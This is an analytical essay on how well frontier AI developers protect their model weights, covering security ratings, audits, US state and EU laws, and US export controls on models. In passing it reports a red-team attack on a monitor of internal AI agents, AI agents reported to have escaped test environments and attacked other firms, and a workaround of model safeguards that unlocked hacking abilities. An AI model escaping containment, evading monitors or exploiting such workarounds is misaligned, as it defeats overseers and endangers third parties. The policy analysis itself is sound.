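Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, when its own policy would recommend roughly SL4, but its target date for a "strong majority" of a long list of basic security improvements is 1 July 2027. In October it added data-centre physical security and the security of the platforms underneath its models to the list, because it is building more of its own data centres. Anthropic also warns in the roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". No company could honestly promise more,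 but this means that its promise to maintain ASL-3 is a commitment to make an effort and doesn't guarantee that its defences will work.

### The Financial Times account of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing security assessments and two unnamed people. Reuters couldn't verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, has studied both companies' security. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, she said on the record that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against China.

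Rosen directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to Newmoney's *Financial Times*, which also stresses that the rating estimates resilience and doesn't mean anyone has stolen a model. She said stronger protection would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees, all of which could slow development. She also thinks the companies need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the labs could do a lot more and that somebody should require them to.

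Neither company immediately answered Reuters, but both responded to the original story. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed cooperation between companies and governments. OpenAI called the security of its models a core priority and said it uses several layers of defence, including AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. In their replies, as the press relayed them, neither company gave a security level or disputed the one reported.

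The report adds little about state attackers, since Anthropic had already admitted in August that it couldn't reliably stop them. What's new is that both companies may be below SL3. Gupta takes the rating to mean that current protections can deter cybercriminals. That is true of a company at SL3 but less clearly true of one just below it, because a small shortfall could be a few missing documents or an unguarded route to the weights.

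The meaning of the rating also depends on which version of SL3 the assessors used. RAND had published its detailed list of SL3 controls little more than three months before the story appeared, and it expects companies to need at least six months to adopt them. Gupta and Reuters don't name the assessors or describe their method, so the public accounts don't show which version was used. Rosen's agreement makes the rating more credible, but she may be relying on some of the same assessments.

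Earlier accounts of OpenAI's security are also second-hand. Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims*, which also relays Financial Times reporting, described changes the company made in 2025. OpenAI kept important technology on offline computers, scanned fingerprints at office doors, blocked internet connections unless someone approved them, and let only cleared staff discuss certain projects. These are sensible measures against corporate spies, but readers can't tell from the list how many systems they cover.

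### What outside reviewers have looked at

The assessments behind the December story may be the most relevant outside ratings of weight security, but they aren't public. The published reviews mostly cover other subjects. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed what Anthropic's first risk report said about automated research, using information that Anthropic hadn't made public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The review shows that an outside reviewer can use confidential information and publish disagreements without revealing that information.

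METR also came closer to testing security. One of its staff spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. This is better evidence than a list of controls because it tested a defence directly, but that defence is meant to detect misbehaving models rather than theft.

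Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also ask for one, but thezvi notes that it hadn't done so for the August report. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not whether the weights are safe.

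### Why a rating is weak evidence

A company can assess its own safeguards honestly and still be wrong. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, introduced in May 2025, included filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. For the next eleven months, those filters didn't run on traffic from outside contractors who rated the models' answers. About 133 million exchanges involving about 50,000 people went unfiltered, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later found the gap, disclosed it and raised its earlier estimate of the risk. An egress limit could fail in the same way, and the company couldn't count on a thief who exploited the failure to report it.

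Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to catch such errors, but a company can't give it up entirely, because a public list of each control's weaknesses would save an attacker months of work.

Even an accurate rating describes what a company has built. To learn whether it works, somebody has to attack it, and one failed attack proves little. Suppose that testers want to be 95% confident that a given grade of attacker would succeed less than 20% of the time, the upper limit of RAND's lowest score. If every test attack fails, the number of attacks *n* has to satisfy

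0.8ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 14.

RAND's maximum budget for the third grade is $1 million per operation, so 14 attacks would cost up to $14 million, which a frontier developer can afford. At the fifth grade, they would cost up to $14 billion. The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent and that the defences stay the same, whereas a sensible company would fix each flaw as soon as the testers found it. A company that claims SL3 could test much of that claim, but experiments are unlikely to establish that any company meets SL5.

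### What an auditor could publish

Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers offer a starting point. A reviewer has to state what kinds of material the company redacted, whether the stated reasons are good, and whether any of the hidden material affects the reviewer's disagreements with the report. None of this reveals the material itself. An audit of weight security could go further:

| Subject | What the auditor could publish | What should stay confidential |
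|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of sites and copies of the weights inspected | Locations and network layout |
| Test attacks | The attackers' number, time, budget and starting access | Tools and routes |
| Results | How many attacks reached the weights, and how long staff took to notice | The flaws that let them in |
| Operation | Whether each main control ran throughout the period | Settings and thresholds |
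| Repairs | The share of serious flaws fixed within a set time | Flaws still open |
| Independence | Who paid, and whether the company could change the text | Names of staff interviewed |

The row on operation would have been the useful one in the case of the missing biological filters, because the company had described a control that wasn't running everywhere. Coverage matters just as much, because a thief will look for a copy of the weights that the auditor didn't inspect.

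Test results are the most sensitive information to publish. If three of 14 attacks reached the weights, publishing that immediately would tell intelligence services that the company was worth attacking. The auditor could give the company a fixed period for repairs, perhaps 90 days, then repeat the successful attacks and publish both sets of results. The deadline would have to hold even if the repairs failed, because otherwise the results for the companies with the worst security would never be published.

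## Legal duties to protect weights, with lessons from other industries

Illinois will be the first American state to make AI developers hire outside auditors. But its law, like those of California, New York and the European Union, doesn't set a fixed level of security for weights, such as one of the levels on RAND's scale. These laws mostly require developers to say how they protect their weights, and a developer can meet that requirement by honestly describing a weak plan. A law that required a certain level of security would be harder to satisfy, but somebody would have to define the level and check that companies reach it.

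### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and for the buildings and machines that hold them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the cybersecurity duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce it starting a year later.

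The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains what "adequate" means. Signing it is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. A signatory first sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers it expects. It must then have measures that meet the goal. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the main kinds: fixing exploitable flaws, keeping intruders off the network, protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders.

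The code therefore requires more than publication, but the company still decides whether to plan for hostile states. It's also unclear how much protection against insiders is enough. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers theft by ordinary employees but not by those with access to the systems that process the weights, and a regulator could reasonably ask whether that satisfies the code.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. If open models keep overtaking closed ones after about six months, as in Epoch AI's stricter test, the commitment will cover each closed model for only about six months after its release.

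### Three American states

The state laws apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

| Law | Duty on weights | In force | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate protection, which signatories of the code can show by meeting their Security Goal | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
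| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | January 2027 | Attorney General, with a role for the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | A published framework that covers cybersecurity, plus yearly independent audits | January 2027 | Attorney General, possibly with the state emergency agency | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

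In California, a developer must describe in its framework how it stops insiders and outsiders from changing or transferring unreleased weights without permission (Mayer Brown, 2025). It may redact details to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). The developer must follow its framework and can be fined for a false promise, but it can weaken the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic could have narrowed its protection against insiders this way under the law.

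New York nearly went further than California. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the original RAISE bill for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections and safeguards. The governor negotiated an amendment, signed in March 2026, that replaced the text with one closer to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

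The audits in Illinois are the most useful addition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls them "compliance audits", which suggests that auditors will check whether a company follows the law and its own framework, not whether the framework would prevent theft. Such an audit might still have caught Anthropic's missing biological filters. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* says only the attorney general enforces the Illinois law, while McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the emergency agency does too.

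The state fines are small. A $1 million fine is less than a tenth of the $14 million that thorough test attacks at RAND's third level could cost. A European fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. Bad publicity may worry a developer more than a state fine, but only if the violation becomes public.

The state laws may not require developers to report theft alone, such as when a spy copies the weights and runs them in secret. California counts the exfiltration of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the New York State Senate's amended text follows the same pattern. Signatories of the European code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of the weights, within five days of learning of it. This rule is much better for finding out how often theft happens, although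 the reports go to the AI Office and not to the public.

### The Commission's first requests

In the last week of August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act for the first time. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The other went to developers and covered safety and security, including outside evaluations of their models and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients of the second set, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

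The companies replied, and on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other firms. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the new replies arrived on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

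The legal dispute about these incidents could affect weight security, although none of them involved stolen weights. The AI Act has exemptions for research, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. If internal testing falls outside the Act, a company could argue that its unreleased models do too.

### What RAND learned from older industries

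*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined how other American industries get private firms to invest in security. The researchers chose regimes that apply mainly to organisations outside government and that differ in who runs them, whether firms must take part, and whether they protect data or physical sites. The study counts seven regimes, but its overview lists eight: chemical plants, nuclear power, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, and two sets of rules for government contractors. The researchers also held 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and the security industry, but spoke to few current employees of AI labs.

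The study's cases were not selected for their success, and there is little public data on how secure the regulated firms are. The study is therefore better evidence about how to make firms comply than about whether compliance prevents theft.

The researchers found four elements that a regime needs. When one was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more common. The last column shows what laws and new standards have added for AI since the study.

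| Element | What it requires | AI in 2025, according to RAND | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | A body with legal powers, experts and enough staff | Possible candidates, none yet equipped for the job | The AI Office in Europe, state enforcers but no federal regulator in the US |
| Security requirements | Clear measures or outcomes | Underdeveloped, with companies using a patchwork of standards | RAND's 262 controls for SL3, without legal force |
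| Verification | Audits, inspections or technical tests | Voluntary checks at some companies | Yearly audits in Illinois under the new law |
| Enforcement | Fines, lost licences or contracts, bad publicity | Hard to identify in a largely unregulated industry | Fines in the EU and California, soon also in New York and Illinois |

All four elements now exist, but no single regulator has them all. The European regulator can impose large fines but has no detailed standard for protecting weights. RAND has one but can't enforce it.

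### How the rules for chemical plants worked

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards are probably the closest precedent for a legal duty to protect weights, because they were meant to stop people from stealing or sabotaging something dangerous. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. A plant's owner might not spend enough on security, since most of the harm from an attack would fall on other people. Likewise, if a stolen model helped someone attack a hospital, most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer, so the developer might also spend too little on security.

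The rules covered only sites that held more than a set quantity of certain chemicals. Once the government designated a site as high-risk, the owner assessed its weaknesses and wrote a security plan to meet 18 standards, such as deterring theft, controlling access and securing computers. The standards specified the results required, and the owner chose how to achieve them. A university with dangerous chemicals in one laboratory, for example, could control access to that building instead of fencing the whole campus. Government inspectors reviewed the plan and helped improve it. If they found a gap, the owner usually got a deadline to fix it before facing a penalty.

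A similar rule for AI could require developers to prevent bulk copying of their weights but let them choose between an egress limit and an isolated network. However, flexible standards didn't keep the chemical programme up to date. Government auditors found in 2020 that officials hadn't reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and that some sites considered it irrelevant to them. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it.

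### How well the comparison fits AI

Frontier developers are easier to regulate closely because there are so few of them. American health-privacy law covers more than a million organisations, and the office enforcing it once had only 60 investigators, about one for every 17,000 organisations. The AI Office has added 38 people, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. They have many other companies and duties to cover, but they could still examine each frontier developer in some depth.

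Having few firms also makes confidentiality harder. Mitch and colleagues suggest that a regulator publish yearly security results without naming the labs, but if there are only five labs, an intelligence service could probably guess which one had the worst result. The regulator may also depend on those labs for expertise and access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May 2026, after four or five meetings with Anthropic, the Commission still couldn't say whether it would get access to Mythos. When journalists asked how the Commission would keep such access out of the wrong hands, its spokesman gave no specifics.

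AI also changes faster than chemistry does. The state laws use training computation to decide which models are dangerous enough to cover. If the computation needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, the past rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take

10²⁶ ÷ 2³ ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations

two years later, and a company that trained only such models would fall outside all three state laws. The revenue threshold has a similar gap, because a well-funded lab with no product could hold a frontier model. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) itself acknowledges that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and require further legislation.

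The most serious difference is that there is no agreed test of whether weights are adequately protected. A chemical inspector can check the locks and count the drums to see if any are missing, but copying weights leaves the originals in place. Mitch and colleagues propose outcome standards with "measurable" results, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from stealing or tampering with the weights. But such thefts may go undetected and realistic tests would cost too much, so a regulator would mostly have to judge whether the developer's plan is convincing.

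### The case for mandatory standards

The main argument for mandatory standards is that developers don't bear all the harm from a theft and fear falling behind if they alone spend more on security. Anthropic, for example, says it can't commit to SL4 unless others do. The electricity industry had a similar problem. Some companies didn't follow its voluntary standards, so the industry body asked for legal powers to enforce them and got those powers in 2005.

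Mitch and colleagues outline a federal regime that would require developers of the riskiest models to plan for attacks by nation states. Hackers from the National Security Agency or the cybersecurity agency CISA, which already test defence contractors for free, would test the developers' security by attacking their systems. A lab would have perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million, with further penalties for each day of delay, and the regulator could halt training or deployment. They also recommend that the government share intelligence with labs and give them access to its staff vetting, which labs can't easily buy for themselves.

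The researchers compare this option with security conditions on federal contracts, an industry certificate, and voluntary cooperation. They rate it best for security but most burdensome for industry. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the researchers leave the choice to readers, depending on how dangerous each reader thinks AI is.

Critics object that fixed rules become outdated quickly and reward paperwork, and older regimes provide good evidence for both complaints. In the payment-card industry, some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. The Pentagon later required outside assessments for many contractors.

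These failures are a stronger argument against self-certification than against mandatory rules. A regulator could require a short list of basic controls, test them with real attacks and review the list every year. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce such standards, so that updates don't require a new law.

SL3 is the best place to start, because RAND has already specified the controls and a developer can afford realistic test attacks at that level. A detailed rulebook for SL5 would be premature while engineers still disagree about whether the hardware it requires works. Strict rules could also slow American developers while Chinese competitors face no equivalent, but SL3 should slow development much less than the isolated networks of SL5.

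## United States controls on exporting models

US export controls can limit who may receive model weights. The American state laws don't do this, though they make developers describe how they protect their weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most capable closed models anywhere in the world. It never enforced the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

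### How export controls work

BIS lists controlled goods, software and technology, and gives each class a code. Whether a company needs a licence to export an item depends on the item's class, destination, recipient and intended use. Some rules contain exceptions that let a company export without applying for a licence. If a licence is needed and no exception applies, BIS reviews the company's application, starting from a presumption of approval or denial for certain items and recipients.

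BIS's country group D:5 contains China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under American arms embargoes. The AI rules treat Macau the same way, and "embargoed countries" below includes it. The rules also depend on where a company has its headquarters, so the London office of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

Controls can still apply to an item after it leaves the United States, if the owner sends it to another country or transfers it to someone else within the same country. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. This affects AI labs in particular because many of their technical staff aren't American.

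BIS can also notify a company by private letter that certain transactions need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular customers, and a public rule often follows.

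### The January 2025 rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also created a classification for model weights, 4E091. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), this would have been the first American export control on weights.

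The class covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. California, New York and Illinois later used the same threshold in their laws. Published weights were exempt, so a developer could still release an open model of any size.

A closed model was also exempt if its training had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one. BIS would judge capability by averaging widely used benchmarks, and a developer unsure of the result could ask BIS to confirm it. The comparison applied to any closed model, including one made by retraining an open model. A lightly retrained version of an older open model would therefore not normally have needed a licence, and a company could also avoid the control by publishing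 its modified version.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text, lists 18 partners that the rule favoured, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies headquartered there or in the United States could receive controlled weights without applying for a licence if they stored them outside the embargoed countries, in a facility that met the rule's security conditions. Everyone else needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default.

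The rule was more lenient about employees. Permanent regular employees of American and partner-country companies could see controlled weights without a deemed-export licence, whatever their nationality. This spared the labs a lot of paperwork but left them responsible for guarding against insiders.

### Weights trained abroad

The same licence requirement applied to the weights of sufficiently large closed models trained abroad on chips subject to American controls, even if the weights had never been in the United States. BIS already used this approach, called a foreign direct product rule, for foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A controlled model that was compressed or retrained abroad remained controlled.

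BIS would have struggled to enforce this, since it can't easily see what a foreign company does with a file on its own machines. The rule therefore relied on cloud companies, many of which are American. If a customer from outside the partner countries wanted to train such a model on rented machines, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. The cloud company then had to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to do so.

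Cloud companies that wanted to ship large numbers of chips abroad could apply for approval as "validated end users", which came with further limits. They needed permission to train a controlled model outside the partner countries, but they could fine-tune one there with up to 25% of the operations used in its original training. They could also let foreign customers query a model. Under the rule, such queries would become prohibited only if equivalent restrictions applied to computers in the United States.

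### One model under the rule

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and matching the best published model would take 2 × 10²⁶. The closed model is above both thresholds, so its weights belong to class 4E091. The table shows how the rule would have treated several recipients.

| Recipient | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| A British bank that stores the weights in London | No licence application, if the site meets the security conditions |
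| The same bank, storing them in Brazil | The same |
| A Brazilian bank that stores the weights in São Paulo | Licence needed, and BIS would presume refusal |
| The London office of a Chinese company | Licence needed, and BIS would presume refusal |
| A Chinese citizen on the developer's permanent staff in California | No licence |
| A Brazilian customer who only sends queries | No licence |
| The whole world, through publication | No licence |

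A developer needed a licence to give the weights to one Brazilian bank, but not to publish them for everyone, including the Chinese army. This gap may have mattered little in practice, because few companies would give away an expensive closed model to avoid a licence application. But the rule still depended on developers' commercial interest in keeping their weights private.

Suppose that six months later another company publishes the weights of a better model, which would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match. The American model used only 3 × 10²⁶, so it is no longer controlled and the Brazilian bank can receive it. This exemption was sensible, and the European code contains a similar one. However, the American test compared training operations, so an efficiently trained closed model might have become exempt while it was still more capable than any open model.

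### The security conditions

The conditions for storing weights abroad were more specific than anything in the state laws or the European code. The data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, plus some controls from the NIST catalogue that RAND later adapted for SL3. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server areas couldn't have windows, and the operator had to vet anyone with unescorted access and run an insider-threat programme.

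The rule also contained a kind of egress limit. Operators had to work out how much data each interface to the weights needed to send, then monitor the flow and cap it at that rate. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a 2-terabyte model, the critical rate is

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 127 kilobytes per second.

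A busy service would easily exceed this, so in practice most customers would have had to use such an interface. A thief could also have beaten the six-month test by compressing the file. But even an imperfect cap with a yearly inspection would have been stricter than anything American law now requires for weights held abroad.

### Non-enforcement and rescission

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

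The text nonetheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed it through a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule confirms that BIS never enforced the old one.

The United States no longer has a licence requirement written specifically for model weights. The National Law Review (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) both report that the November rule removed class 4E091 and the related provision for models trained abroad. The rule also removed the exception for partner countries and the approval scheme for data centres, along with their security conditions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept two parts of the 2025 rule, a licence exception for chip manufacturing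 and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made advanced chips, neither of which covers weights.

BIS still has general powers over military and intelligence uses, and could try to block a particular transfer by letter. It can also use its new chip controls to discourage companies from supplying models to China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS interprets these controls as covering chips for a data centre whose customer is based outside China but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A chip seller that has reason to know this may need a licence for the chips, although nobody needs one specifically for the weights.

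### Limits on renting chips

Chips affect how much a thief can do with stolen weights. Chinese companies need a licence to buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently still rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this with a surge of chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the November rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting chips abroad.

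A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit equals about 758 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing the chips between buildings.

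The limit is low for anyone who wants to train a frontier model. At 16 bits per operation, 12 million TPP gives a peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If training uses 40% of that peak, reaching 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about ten and a half years. Running a finished model takes far less. The limit leaves room for 94 servers with eight H100s each, and Mistral Large 3 can run on one server of that kind if the operator compresses it. A thief could therefore run dozens of copies of a stolen model that size without exceeding the limit. The rule is a much better defence against a rival that wants to train its own model than against one that has already stolen somebody else's.

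The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there haven't been exported. It also exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those on shopping sites and social networks. Foreign data centres that already provided the restricted access have 90 days from the rule's effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

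Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned recipients are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's list also includes the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

The rule's most demanding part requires a seller to find out how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Without this presumption, a seller could protect itself by not asking. A January 2026 BIS rule had already made licences for certain chip exports to China depend on the buyer screening its users to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal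 Register, 2026).

Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for all of this. It told companies in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over remote access, and that Congress hasn't passed it. BIS's position is probably strongest for new shipments, because it clearly can license the export of a chip and ask how the buyer will use it. Its position is weaker for chips already abroad, where it has to argue that an operator who starts renting them to a Chinese company has "transferred" them, even though they haven't moved.

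BIS also says that a 2023 rule already covered data centres where a company from an embargoed country used more than half the computing power, and it wants companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Many companies had apparently read the 2023 rule as covering only the sale of chips.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

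Five months before the November rule, the Commerce Department went further than the AI Diffusion Rule had in a dispute with Anthropic over two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, republished by Mondaq (2026), an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The workaround reportedly gave the researchers unrestricted use of the models' hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

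On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. The requirement applied to foreign persons everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models.

Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone, including American customers. The company had no quick way to tell the two groups apart. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship, and an American company's account may have users from many countries.

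Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter contained no exemption for Fable 5. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

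Another AI developer announced on 26 June that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this arrangement, which the developer called a short-term step. A trusted-partner list solves the identification problem by naming permitted users in advance. But everyone else has to wait, including honest companies that need the model to defend themselves, and outsiders may never learn why some organisations are on the list.

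### Whether access is an export

According to Mayer Brown, the letter seems to have been the first time the Commerce Department treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The firm also considered it new that the letter treated the use of a model over the internet as an export.

BIS had long taken the opposite view of software that runs on someone else's server. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS didn't consider it an export when a company let foreigners use software on an American server, as long as they couldn't download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown counts three official opinions taking this view, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the BIS website when it wrote. A closed-weight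 model offered through an interface fits this description well.

The Commerce Department gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 Act that lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence service in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

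Critics of the letter have three main objections besides the one about access:

- The law defines controlled technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter didn't identify any item for which the models were needed.
- The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner in the world, including a Canadian using the model for ordinary office work.
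- The government singled out one company through a private letter, although other companies' models may have had similar weaknesses.

The objection about countries is hard to answer from the text of the regulation. The government could reply that an online service can't reliably tell a Russian intelligence officer from a Canadian office worker, so a narrower order would have been easy to evade. That argument is reasonable in practice, but it doesn't widen the regulation's scope. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

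The objection about secrecy also has some merit. The government didn't publish the letter when it sent it, so Just Security's lawyers had to guess at its legal basis from press reports. They also noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. A public rule with technical criteria for dangerous models would have applied to every developer. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could still issue one through its category for new technologies that don't yet have a permanent place on its list.

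A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the directive because the company used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. Lifting the restrictions solved the practical problem for such customers, but the government could again treat access to a model as an export. Any company offering AI over the internet might then need licences for its foreign users, and perhaps for foreign staff who use its models at work. The 2026 letter stopped permanent foreign employees from even using the models, although the 2025 rule would have let them see the weights themselves.

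### What a licence can stop

A licence requirement works on people who apply for a licence or fear punishment for not applying. It could stop an American developer from installing its weights at a bank in a risky country, or make the bank improve its security first, but it can't prevent theft because a thief has no reason to apply.

Export rules could still reduce the risk of theft indirectly by keeping weights out of poorly guarded places. The 2025 rule tried to do this. Its security conditions may have been more useful than its list of favoured countries, because a copy in a friendly country is still easy to steal if the building is poorly protected. Since the rule's rescission, developers have had to rely mostly on contracts and their own judgement to keep weights out of such places.

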